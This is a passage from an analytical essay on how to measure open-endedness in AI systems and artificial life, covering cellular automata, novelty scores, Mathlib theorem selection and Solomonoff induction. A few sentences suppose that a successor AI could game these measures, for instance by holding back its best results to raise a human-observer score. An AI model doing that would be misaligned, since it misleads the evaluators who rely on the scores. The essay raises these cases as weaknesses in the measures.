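The factory that copies one device forever gets no credit from the other measures, provided it doesn't cheat, but here it approaches the highest score possible for objects of that complexity. If the device has an index of 20, the 2023 equation gives the factory 0 after the first device, 243 million after the second, 437 million after the tenth and 480 million after the hundredth, and the score barely rises after that. The successor criterion assigns the factory no value. An assessor who looked only at growth could mark the factory down for the plateau, but adding a random serial number that got longer every year would make the score grow again.

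The unconscious theorem-prover scores zero if it records each theorem once, however deep the theorems are, but it may score extremely well if it prints two copies of everything. Long, cluttered theorems would count for much more than short ones, so a page of routine algebra would score far higher than the statement that there are infinitely many primes. By the flame argument, any high score would be a false positive, and even someone who values mathematics for its own sake would have no reason to accept this ranking.

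The happy society that no longer invents anything also scores high, since it has many copies of its songs, tools and recipes. The criterion ranks it low, so the measure fails here too. The score does not depend on the society's happiness, although some readers will think the society deserves a high score. It would be the same if everyone there died tomorrow and left the instruments and recordings in good condition.

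## Can limited evidence show endless novelty?

An assembly index describes objects that already exist, but the other three measures involve claims about an endless future. Anyone deciding on a successor will have watched it for only a limited time.

The simplest claim of endless novelty is that for every time there is a later time with something new. Suppose a real theorem-prover has found a new result every day for ten years. The claim is true if it carries on forever and false if it stops tomorrow, but the ten-year record is the same in both cases. The happy society has invented nothing for a thousand years, but it might start inventing tomorrow and never stop, so its record doesn't refute the claim.

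One black swan refutes the claim that every swan is white and proves that there is a black swan. The claim that after every time there is a new theorem is harder to test because it combines "every" with "there is". Each new theorem confirms it only for earlier times, and refuting it would require waiting forever and seeing none. The novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues has the same form, because for every artifact there must be a later one that an observer who has stopped learning would predict worse.

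The learnability condition requires that seeing more of the earlier artifacts always improve an observer's prediction of any given later one. If an observer predicts artifact 50 worse after seeing 20 artifacts than after seeing 10, the system isn't learnable, whatever it does later.

To show that learnability fails, an observer has to measure her loss precisely, because the condition concerns the average loss over many identical copies of the system. The observer of the one-pixel television lowers her average loss by about 0.0001 when she sees a 101st frame. In any single run, luck typically changes the difference between her losses after 100 and 101 frames by about 0.02, so she would need roughly 160,000 televisions to detect the improvement with reasonable confidence. A loss that has stopped falling therefore looks much like one that is still falling slowly, and in practice only a clear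 rise refutes learnability. Nobody can confirm learnability, because the condition also covers artifacts that don't exist yet.

### Unbounded activity and linear growth

Bedau and colleagues judge whether a quantity is unbounded by its behavior in the limit, which doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period. Mean activity could climb steadily for six million steps, the length of Channon's typical run of Geb, and still be bounded because it levels off after ten million steps. It could also stay flat for a billion steps and still be unbounded because it climbs steadily forever afterward.

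Zhu and Van Roy require linear growth, meaning that from some moment on, the agent's average bit-equivalent never falls below a line with a positive slope. They don't specify the slope or the moment, so any finite record with a positive average is compatible with the condition.

The restaurant-goer doesn't achieve open-ended learning, because his average can't exceed the logarithm of the number of dinners. But he could appear to achieve it for a long time. If his average followed that ceiling, it would stay above a line with a slope of 0.00001 nats per dinner from the second dinner until about the 1.4 millionth, and for longer if the slope were smaller. If the assessor chose the slope and the starting moment beforehand, the restaurant-goer could fail her test, but she would be testing a different claim.

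### A horizon and its last artifact

Hughes and colleagues recognize that real observers have a time horizon, $\tau$. They call a system finitely open-ended with horizon $\tau$ if it is open-ended for $t, T < \tau$, and infinitely open-ended if it remains so on any timescale.

Read literally, the definition allows no system to be finitely open-ended. Novelty requires every artifact to have a later one that is harder to predict, and the last artifact inside the horizon has no later one to compare it with. For example, in the random walk with a horizon of 13, an observer who has seen three steps has an expected error of 9 on step 12, which is the last step inside the horizon. If the later artifact may lie beyond the horizon, the assessor again has no date by which she can declare a failure.

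One repair is to add a deadline. The harder artifact must arrive within the next $m$ artifacts, and the condition covers only artifacts far enough from the horizon to have had that chance:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T \text{ with } t < T < \tau - m,\ \exists T' \text{ with } T < T' \le T + m:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Finite evidence can count for or against this version. Suppose that the novelty of AdA, DeepMind's agent for simulated worlds, rises steadily for a month and then stops. With a one-week deadline, AdA passes if the assessor watches for three weeks and fails if she watches for six. The random walk still passes, so a deadline fixes only the problem of the edge. A deadline also penalizes slow processes, and one short enough to be practical could fail a civilization that has a quiet century between two great ones.

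### Outlasting the time to repeat

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) replaces endlessness with a finite benchmark. It uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. A rule lists the new value for each of the eight possible combinations of these three values, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules.

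A row of $w$ cells has $2^w$ possible states. If the row is isolated and follows a fixed rule, each state determines the next, so the row starts repeating as soon as a state recurs, which must happen within $2^w$ steps. Adams and colleagues call a $w$-cell part of a larger system *unbounded* if its states or its rules go more than $2^w$ steps without repeating. They call it *innovative* if no isolated row with a fixed rule could go through the same sequence of states. They count a part as open-ended only if it is both.

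A row of $w = 3$ cells has eight possible states. If the ends of the row join to form a ring, Rule 30 turns 100 into 111 and then into 000, where it stays. Rule 84 produces a loop of six steps, from 100 to 110, 010, 011, 001, 101 and back to 100. No fixed rule can produce a longer loop on three cells, because cells that all match will continue to match. If something outside the row changes the rule, 100 might lead to 111 at one step and to 110 at another. No fixed rule allows both, so this path is innovative. To be unbounded as well, the row must go more than eight steps without repeating.

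Adams and colleagues called the changing row the "organism" and tested three ways of changing its rule:

- State-dependent: the new rule depends on the organism's state, its current rule and the state of a second row, the "environment".
- Externally driven: the environment's eight cells spell out the new rule.
- Random: at each step, each entry in the rule has a 50% chance of flipping.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended. State-dependent coupling has two columns, one for an environment as wide as the organism and one for an environment 2.5 times as wide.

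| Cells in the organism | State-dependent, equal width | State-dependent, 2.5 times as wide | Externally driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

Isolated rows necessarily scored zero. With eight cells, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs for the externally driven or random versions. They conclude that only the state-dependent version is scalable, since a larger environment produces more open-ended runs without changing the mechanism. The results support this, but the percentage of open-ended runs still falls from 28 to 5 as the organism grows from three cells to seven.

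The ranking also depends on the details. In *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, Adams (2021) let two rows of three cells change each other's rules and checked every starting point. A row whose rule depended only on the other row's state was never open-ended, although the similar externally driven version had scored highest at that size in 2016. When the row chose at random, at every step, which states its rule would depend on, open-ended paths appeared with every mapping from states to rules that she used.

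"Unbounded" is too strong a word for a three-cell organism that goes more than eight steps without repeating. In the state-dependent version with two rows of three cells, the organism has 8 states and 256 rules and the environment has 8 states, so the whole system has 16,384 configurations and must repeat within that many steps. Anyone can check whether a small system passes, but the benchmark soon becomes too long to simulate for larger ones. At a billion steps a second, running a row of 100 cells for $2^{100}$ steps would take about 40 trillion years.

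Adams and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using innovation as a stand-in for unboundedness in larger systems. But over 99% of their externally driven and random runs were innovative, while typically fewer than 5% of all runs were unbounded. How often the organism changes its rule is a more promising stand-in, because it rose almost in line with the time the organism took to repeat.

### Inspecting the machine instead of the record

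An assessor could also try to prove endlessness from a successor's design, as Zhu and Van Roy did for the insatiable bandit, whose equations they had written themselves. But no method can do this for every possible program. For example, a program could print a new number every second while it simulates a second program, and stop when the second program stops. It would produce new things forever only if the second program never stopped. A general test for endless novelty would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always solve it.

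*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in certain systems with infinitely many states. If so, among successors of that kind, no general procedure can determine in advance whether the ones most worth testing will keep producing novelty. A real machine has finite memory, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but checking all its states would take far too long.

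López-Díaz and colleagues simulate networks of 100 on-off switches, each controlled by a few others, for a million steps. They don't prove anything undecidable. Their score, $\Omega$, is high if a network keeps entering different cycles of behavior and stays in each for a while. It is zero if a network settles into one cycle or never returns to any state. They compared ordinary networks with versions that switch between sets of rules, contain contradictions or have rules that depend on context. When the networks were uniform and all the switches updated together, changing between sets of rules scored highest with few connections, and context-dependent rules scored highest with many. In irregular networks with random update times, changing between sets of rules scored close to zero.

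They tuned each mechanism to get its best score, so the comparison shows how well each can do rather than how well it usually does. They describe $\Omega$ as a candidate indicator of one aspect of open-endedness within a finite window, which seems right because a successor that never repeated itself would score zero.

### Moving outside the measure

López-Díaz and colleagues also take up an argument by Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who think researchers should study what makes systems open-ended instead of just trying to measure open-endedness. Any measure depends on a model of what the system does, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. Researchers must therefore keep revising the measure, which makes detecting open-endedness an open-ended task.

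*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes a related distinction that Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues draw between variation, innovation and transformation. Variation is something new within the current model of a system, innovation changes the model, and transformation changes the concepts from which people build the model. In chess, a new opening would be variation and a new kind of piece would be innovation. If the players gave up chess to write operas, that would probably be transformation, but an assessor who counted openings would record only that they had stopped playing.

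Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, believe that measuring open-endedness is both possible and important. They argue that once someone has fixed the observer, researchers can test by experiment how well it predicts the system. This makes the measurement objective, but it doesn't meet Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection, because the observer's loss may leave out whatever is new. Revising the loss afterward creates another problem, because an assessor who can redefine novelty whenever a candidate seems to stall can always find something new, so no candidate can fail.

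### Hash Chemistry

Some researchers try to build systems with no ceiling. Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry is a family of simulations in which patterns compete to copy themselves. A hash function scores each pattern by turning it into an arbitrary-looking but fixed number, and the higher score wins. The function can score a pattern of any size, and the number of possible patterns grows enormously with size. With 1,000 types of cell, there are a million possible rows of two cells and $10^{30}$ of ten. Larger patterns therefore always offer a chance of a better score, which Sayama calls the "cardinality leap".

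In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) review the family and run its latest version for 20,000 steps, much longer than the original study, and on larger grids. On grids up to 300 cells wide, the average pattern size stayed at two or three cells, but new patterns kept appearing without clear signs of slowing down. The runs therefore look endless if one counts new patterns, but not if one measures their size.

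On grids 320 to 400 cells wide, one structure took over in half or more of the runs and filled about 65% of the space. It succeeded by occupying space, which gave it more chances to copy itself, and high scores were no longer associated with success. The takeovers happened at different times, so one could still occur in a run that looked settled. The exact threshold is uncertain with ten runs for each size, and in a finer set of runs takeovers began at a width of 302. But a study limited to small grids or short runs would have missed the takeovers.

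### Claims with an end date

The largest structures in Hash Chemistry stop growing when they run out of grid. A real successor will also have limited matter, energy and time, and Adams and colleagues note that such limits may make unbounded evolution physically impossible. Repetition is a smaller worry, because even a 300-bit memory has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Limited memory is a bigger problem for definitions that require endless growth. In Hughes and colleagues' compression version of novelty, there must always be a later artifact whose description is at least one bit longer, so any fixed store of memory eventually runs out, and a real successor could be open-ended only for a time.

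An assessor could therefore test a claim with an end date. Before starting, she would fix the observer, the loss, the horizon, the deadline and the smallest increase in difficulty that counts. She might claim that in every month of the next five years, the candidate will produce something that is harder to predict, by at least that margin, for anyone who stopped learning earlier, and that its past work will help people predict its later work. A single month without such an increase in difficulty would refute the claim. For evolutionary activity, she could require new activity to exceed the shadow's in each of ten equal periods. For the bit-equivalent, she could specify the slope in advance.

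She could also ask whether more resources raise the limit, for instance whether AdA would level off later with more varied tasks and a larger network. *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) uses the related idea of indefinitely scalable complexity, which roughly means that a system's complexity keeps rising as long as someone keeps enlarging the system. Each enlargement is a finite experiment, but again, no series of them can show that complexity would keep rising indefinitely.

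A long record should raise confidence, but not by much. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes a constant but unknown chance of success, gives a rough estimate. If a candidate has passed in each of ten years, its chance of passing in all of the next ten is 11/21, or 52%. The chance falls to 10% for the next hundred years, 1% for the next thousand, and zero for all time. The zero comes from the rule's starting assumptions, and knowing how the successor works could justify better odds. But a successor in charge of the future would have far more resources than it had in the test, and in Hash Chemistry, widening the grid by less than a tenth changed what won.

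## Do the measures agree with each other and with people?

Even a claim with an end date depends on the score it uses. Programs that search for interesting things have to score thousands of candidates, so their designers use quicker methods than the four formal measures. Hughes and colleagues define what is interesting through the loss, while these methods use a learner's own progress or a large pretrained model. A few researchers have begun to check such scores against one another and against people's choices.

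### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, began working on machine curiosity around 1990. In his theory, a learner stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for ways to store it in fewer bits. An observation is interesting if it helps the learner find a better compressor. The reward, called compression progress, is the number of bits that the new compressor saves on the same record $h$:

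$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs to store $h$.

A learner that stores a thousand positions of the coin-tossing machine as separate numbers needs about 8 bits for each, or 8,000 in all. Once it discovers that the counter always moves by one, it needs only one bit per toss, or 1,000 in all, so the discovery earns a reward of 7,000 bits. No later discovery can shorten the record further, because the tosses are random. The machine therefore yields one reward and then becomes boring, although it counts as open-ended forever under the measure based on novelty and learnability.

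The score depends heavily on the learner. A learner that already knew the rule would score zero, as would one too weak to find it. Gangloff (2026) objects in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that such scores come from a learner's own exploration and don't depend on what humans select.

### Novelty according to an image model

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, use an image model in place of a human observer. Their method, ASAL, searches a family of simulations for the most open-ended one. For each candidate it does the following:

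1. It runs the simulation and turns its state at several moments into images.
2. A model such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the internet, converts each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists.
3. For each image, ASAL finds the most similar earlier image from the same run.
4. It averages these similarities and prefers the simulation with the lowest average.

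If $z_T$ is the list for the image at time $T$, the novelty of that image is

$$1 - \max_{T' < T} \langle z_T, z_{T'} \rangle$$

If the most similar earlier image has a similarity of 0.95, the new image scores 0.05. Kumar and colleagues chose such models because the models' representations are often similar to those of humans.

The score can't stay high forever. If the model described each image with two numbers, each image would be an arrow from the center of a circle, and similarity would be the cosine of the angle between two arrows. At most six arrows can all be at least 60 degrees apart, so at most six images could score 0.5 or higher. Real models use hundreds of numbers, which leaves room for vastly more images, but the limit is still finite for any fixed score. Novelty as Hughes and colleagues define it requires prediction errors to keep rising, so the two measures will eventually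 disagree about anything open-ended.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model to ASAL to generate new targets. A person supplies a starting phrase such as "a caterpillar", and ASAL finds a simulation that matches it. The second model is then given a video of the result and proposes the next target, and the cycle repeats for eight rounds. In one version each simulation has to match only the latest target, and in the other it has to match all the targets so far.

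They tried both versions with nine starting phrases in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. The latest-target version had a slightly higher average novelty score, 0.052 against 0.049, even though it built less on its own past. Its score also rose by 0.009 between the first and last rounds, with an uncertainty of 0.004, while the whole-list version's score stayed about level. But the latest-target version's simulations were often unrelated to one another. A purple glider appeared in one run and was gone by the next round. The whole-list version produced sequences in which each stage built on earlier ones, although it sometimes got stuck. For "a flower", the model proposed "fragment" in all of the last four rounds.

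### Asking a language model

An agent that picks tasks only by how fast it is improving can indefinitely practice trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three. OMNI, a method that Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed to prevent this. It gives a language model a list of the tasks that the agent already does well and uses the model to label the remaining ones as interesting or boring. The agent then practices tasks on which it is improving, and rarely gets one labeled boring.

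Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses the language model to invent the tasks. Given similar tasks from an archive, the model proposes a new one and writes the code for a simulated environment for attempting it. The system then uses a model to judge whether the task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive. If so, an agent trains on it, and the result goes into the archive to guide later proposals.

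Both methods assume that a language model's judgments of what is interesting match people's. Gangloff notes that exploring agents of this kind use a model's judgments without comparing them with what people actually select.

### 262,144 cellular automata

In the Game of Life, every cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbors are alive. That makes 18 combinations, so there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible rules of this type. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested all of them for patterns that copy themselves, running each rule from two random starting densities on a 64-by-64 grid for 256 steps. A rule passed if the number of separate clusters kept rising or copies of the same pattern accumulated, and 20,152 rules (7.7%) passed.

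Yin compared the results with ASAL's novelty scores for the same rules. The rank correlation was −0.002, indistinguishable from zero even with so many rules. He concludes that self-replication is independent of visual novelty. This is slightly too strong, because a correlation near zero rules out a steady trend but could also occur if self-replicating rules clustered at middling scores.

The label for self-replication is also unreliable. When Yin reran a sample for twice as long, 66% of the rules that had originally failed now passed. But this probably doesn't explain the result. Suppose that the longer runs are right, that the census missed those rules at random, and that the novelty score ranks every true self-replicator above every other rule. I calculate that the correlation would still be about 0.16. The label also carries some information, because a model using a few simple properties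 of the rules ranked a rule labeled self-replicating above one that wasn't in about 85% of pairs. The best predictor was how little the number of live cells changed from step to step.

The two scores seem to measure different things. Self-replication is closer to copy number than to open-endedness. A rule that fills the grid with copies of one pattern is a small version of the factory that copies one device forever. Yin says that many self-replicating rules look repetitive, so an image-based novelty score should rank them low.

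### What mathematicians select

Gangloff's study, a preprint by a single author, compares scores with human choices. Most of the data come from Mathlib, a library that contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems with proofs a computer can check. Contributors have marked 3,205 of these theorems as the main results of their files, curators have put some on lists such as "100 theorems", and the documentation refers to 1,684 by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. A good score should rank these theorems above others in the same branch of mathematics. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each score ranked the chosen theorem above the other one, where 50% is chance.

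| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty compared with earlier theorems | 57 | 51 | 47 |
| Later use in other proofs | 58 | 63 | 63 |
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| Longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| Language model's rating of the statement | 76 | 81 | 77 |
| All features available when the theorem is new | 78 | 83 | 83 |
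| Those features and the language model together | 81 | 87 | 84 |

The novelty score is one minus a theorem's similarity to the closest earlier theorem, which is essentially ASAL's method applied to theorems. It did little better than chance. Surprise did worse on the lists and names. In about 70% of pairs, a general language model could predict the listed or named theorem more easily than the other one. This may be partly because well-known theorems appear often in training data, but it is a problem for any measure that equates interest with unpredictability.

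None of these scores is one of the four formal measures, but two resemble them. Counting later use is similar to Channon's rule that a component stays active as long as something uses it. The length of the chain beneath a theorem is a little like an assembly index, because it reflects how much construction the theorem rests on. If the resemblance is close enough to matter, mathematicians' choices follow depth of construction more closely than they follow novelty or reuse.

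The order changes for definitions. Later use identified the main definition in 68% of pairs, against 61% for the features available at the start and 55% for the language model. An assessor who had chosen a score by checking it on theorems would have chosen the wrong one for definitions. A successor may well produce kinds of output on which nobody has checked any score.

The scores also did not reliably separate real theorems from padding. For 1,467 selected theorems, a language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. With trivial variants removed, the language-model judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. Gangloff's combined features reached 62%, but mostly because they included the text before the theorem in its file, which its author had written with the theorem in mind. Without that text they reached 33%,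 compared with 21% for random choice, and even this small advantage disappeared on types of variant that were not in the training data. OMNI relies on a language model to spot dull variations. The judges in this study were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

The mathematicians largely agreed with one another. A single set of weights on the features kept 91% to 99% of the ability to predict each group's choices, where the groups were contributors, curators and the people who name theorems. Using separate weights for each branch of mathematics made the predictions slightly worse. In a set of research papers, individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these differences were small compared with what they shared.

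Gangloff acknowledges that selection is an imperfect sign of interest. A theorem can get onto a list because it is easy to teach, and a famous author's result attracts more attention than an equally good one by an obscure author. Still, mathematicians made these choices for their own reasons, before anyone thought of using them to test a score.

### Several scores for one simulated society

*TerraLingua*, which studies a population of language-model agents, comes closer to a direct comparison because it applies several scores to the same runs. For novelty, a language model compares each new artifact with all the earlier ones and rates it from 0 (redundant) to 5, and the final score is the average of five ratings. To trace lineages, a model infers which earlier artifacts influenced a new one from what its maker could see and remember. The complexity score combines vocabulary, sentence structure,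 how hard the text is to compress and how hard it is for a language model to predict.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world, five times each. In the standard version, food is scarce and agents can read and change artifacts freely. Five of the versions give the flavor of the results:

| Version of the world | Highly novel artifacts | Average complexity | Depth of lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
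| Plentiful food and longer memory | 1.06% | 0.63 | fairly shallow |
| Making an artifact costs energy | 0.98% | 0.60 | intermediate |
| Standard | 0.21% | 0.68 | deepest |
| Agents told to be creative | 0.19% | 0.73 | intermediate |
| Agents can't read artifacts | 0.12% | 0.60 | shallow |

The top-ranked world depends on the score. The world with plentiful food had five times the standard world's share of highly novel artifacts, but its longest lineages averaged 102 steps, compared with 175 in the standard world. *TerraLingua* attributes the extra novelty to noisier generation and argues that novelty counts as open-ended only when it comes with persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity.

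That is a reasonable position, but the scores also have problems. Early artifacts easily look novel because they have few predecessors. A note at step 0 that reads "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5. Populations with plentiful food lasted about 420 steps on average and standard ones about 1,670, so a larger share of their artifacts came early. Run length can't be the whole explanation, because the populations told to be creative died out even sooner and had few highly novel artifacts. The complexity score has a different weakness. Random letters resist compression and are hard for a language model to predict, so they would do well on at least those two parts of the score.

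None of these three studies calculates more than one of the four formal measures on the same system. Yin compares an image score with self-replication, Gangloff compares stand-ins for interest with human choices, and *TerraLingua* uses scores of its own. The disagreements they found are a reason for caution about the formal measures, but don't show how often those measures would conflict in practice.

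### Different properties or poor instruments?

When measures disagree about a successor, an assessor needs to know whether they measure different properties or the same one. Height and weight can disagree about which of two people is bigger without either measurement being wrong, but if two bathroom scales disagree about one person's weight, at least one of them is wrong.

She could begin by taking each measurement twice. If a score changes a lot when she reruns the system or watches it for longer, it can't agree closely with anything else. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.6 with themselves on a repeat measurement, their correlation with each other would be only about 0.6 even if they measured exactly the same property. A correlation of 0.5 between them would then be weak evidence that they measure different properties, though it would be strong evidence if both scores were highly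 repeatable. But a repeatable score can still be wrong. Gangloff's two language-model judges agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.895, and could still share the same mistakes.

Next, she could measure each property in two ways. Kumar and colleagues used DINOv2, a model trained only on images, as well as CLIP. If the novelty scores from both models agreed, and two separate methods of tracing lineages agreed, but the novelty scores did not match the lineage results, then novelty and lineage depth would be different properties. If the two novelty scores disagreed, at least one of the models would be measuring novelty badly. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended this kind of comparison for personality tests in 1959, and it would work here too.

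An assessor also needs to test the measures on systems where the correct result is known. Agents in *TerraLingua* who can't read artifacts can't build on them, so a sound lineage score should find only shallow lineages there, and it did. Static, the coin-tossing machine and a program that copies one pattern could similarly test measures of novelty, learnability and copy number. When two scores disagree about one of these systems, as compression progress and learnability do about the coin-tossing machine, the assessor can see why.

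A harder test is whether a score predicts something its designer didn't build in. Gangloff trained the combined features on curated lists as they stood at four past dates, then checked how the features ranked theorems that the curators added later. They typically ranked these theorems above 87% to 89% of the candidates, up to two and a half years before they were added. An assessor could test whether a successor's score in one year predicts which of its products people still use or discuss several years later.

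Agreement between measures can also mislead, because scores that all rise with size will agree about anything large, as the assembly index and file compression do for long strings. The assessor should therefore compare systems of similar size and age, which would also remove the advantage of short runs in *TerraLingua*.

She can improve or discard a score that measures its property badly, but if the scores are sound and measure different properties, improving them won't tell her which to use. Averaging them wouldn't help either, because she would have to weight, say, novelty against depth of lineage, and nobody has justified a weighting. She would have to go back to the successor criterion and ask which property it is about.

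Scores that agree on ordinary systems may diverge once somebody tries to maximize one of them. *TerraLingua* kept its scores hidden from the agents, which makes them harder to exploit, but a successor's developers would probably know the test. ASAL already searches for the simulations with the highest novelty score, so researchers could check for divergence in advance by measuring how learnable those simulations are, how much evolutionary activity they show and how interesting people find them. If those measures didn't rise with the novelty score, a high score from a successor built to pass the test would mean very little.

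## Whose interest counts

A language model, an image model and a group of mathematicians can rank the same products differently, so an assessor has to choose an observer as well as a score. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It behaves the same way whoever is watching, but it is open-ended for an engineering student and not for a mouse or a superintelligent alien.

### Human observers

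Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, because the point of AI research is to make things that are valuable to people. They allow other observers too, so that the definition can cover biological evolution and AI that exceeds human abilities.

The successor criterion has a problem when the observer is human. Suppose a theorem-prover's results become so advanced that a mathematician who reads a hundred more of them predicts the next one no better. The results are then no longer learnable for her, because learnability requires that seeing more of the history improves prediction. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise would fail the same condition. She therefore can't use her prediction loss to tell a successor that has gone beyond her from one that has started to produce nonsense. Faggella hopes for forms of value that no human could dream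 of, but a human observer would rate a successor lower as soon as it reached them.

Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence. They expect superhuman intelligence to be interesting to humans "only as far as humans can learn to understand it." They also consider a system unsafe if people cannot keep up with it, because nobody can oversee it. They want developers to build systems that help people keep up, either by explaining their workings or by being designed to teach. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) also defines open-endedness relative to an observer. It concedes that this is subjective, but adopts the definition partly because it helps researchers identify risks to a particular observer.

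Using humans as the observers is sensible when assessing a tool, but a successor would then count as worthy to the degree that it kept expanding what humans can follow. That standard suits a tutor better than a successor. A successor could raise its score by holding back its best results and releasing them in an order that humans could easily learn from. If humans died out, the assessor would have to ask what a typical human would have predicted.

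It also matters which humans observe. AlphaZero, a later program than AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself. An average player finds its strategies novel earlier in training than an expert does, but at some point the average player can no longer learn from them. Being unable to learn from a system doesn't prove that it is better at everything. Hughes and colleagues mention simple strategies that even amateurs could learn and that beat re-creations of AlphaZero.

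### The successor as its own judge

A successor with a much larger memory than ours might find its own work open-ended long after humans could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues allow this in principle, and compare it to a person who has a series of "Eureka moments," each surprising and each helping with the next. If the system uses what it observes to improve itself, as any serious candidate successor would, they call it a proxy observer, because the observer is then part of the system.

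Forgetting usually makes a system less open-ended to an observer, as it did for the reader of Wikipedia, but forgetting the right things can make it more so. A machine that counted, kept erasing the rule for counting, and always predicted that later numbers would equal its latest one would be open-ended forever, judged by its own predictions.

The looser definition from Sigaud and colleagues, which requires only that something new keeps appearing, is even easier to satisfy this way. Their proof that such a process must generate infinitely many distinct things assumes that anything the observer considers new differs from everything before it. A successor that played 101 songs in rotation and remembered only the last 100 would find every song new.

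A successor could also pay attention to something easy. Suppose the devices from the factory that copies one design vary slightly and randomly in weight, with a variance of 1. The factory's loss counts only errors about the total weight of everything it has made. After weighing $t$ devices, it predicts the total at step $T$ with an expected squared error of

$$(T-t) + \frac{(T-t)^2}{t}$$

After four devices, the error is 15 for step 10 and 19.25 for step 11. After five, the error for step 10 is 10. The error always rises for later steps and falls with more history, so the factory passes.

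Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before knowing the system. This doesn't exclude the loss based on total weight, because somebody could write that loss down before seeing any factory. The rule doesn't restrict memory either, so the forgetful counter still passes.

A successor that judges itself can't choose a loss without knowing the system being judged, because it is that system. Its makers could choose the loss before building it, but the successor would then be judging itself by their interests, and any interests it developed later would not count.

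### An observer with unlimited computing power

An assessor might try to avoid these problems by imagining a perfect observer. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described a predictor that comes close. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. If $x$ is the record so far, written as zeros and ones, the total weight of the programs that fit it is

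$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U(p)=x*$ means that the computer $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ when it runs $p$. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol, the observer compares the weight of the programs that would print a 1 with the weight of those that would print a 0.

Suppose there were only four programs:

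| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 000000… |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 010101… |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 011011… |
| D | 3 bits | 1/8 | 011111… |

If C is really running, the observer learns as follows:

| Step | Symbol | Chance the observer gave it | C's share of the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
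| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever the observer gives the actual symbol a chance of one half or less, the true program's share at least doubles. C's share starts at 1/8 and can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most three times, once for each bit of the program. The same reasoning applies when the observer considers all programs. A theorem-prover that runs a fixed program of a billion bits, without outside input, can surprise this observer at most a billion times, however long it runs.

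Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives a bound on the total error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$$

$M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the chance that the observer gave to the symbol that actually came next, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence. The proof has three steps:

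1. For any chance $a$ between 0 and 1, $(1-a)^2$ is at most $-\frac{1}{2}\ln a$.
2. Adding up these logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of the product of all the chances, and that product is $M$ for the entire sequence.
3. $M$ for the entire sequence is at least $2^{-K}$, because the shortest program alone contributes that much.

In the example, the total error is 0.75 and the bound is 1.04. Because the total never exceeds a fixed limit, however many symbols the observer sees, the error on each symbol must shrink toward zero, so the observer ends up predicting each next symbol almost perfectly.

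Novelty concerns distant symbols as well as the next one, and the argument covers both. As the record grows, $M$ falls toward a limit that is at least $2^{-K}$. That limit divided by the current value of $M$ is the probability that the observer gives to the entire remaining sequence. This ratio approaches 1. If the loss is the probability that the observer gives to a wrong symbol, it could still rise for later symbols, but its upper bound shrinks toward zero. An assessor who requires any fixed minimum rise in difficulty will therefore eventually fail the prover.

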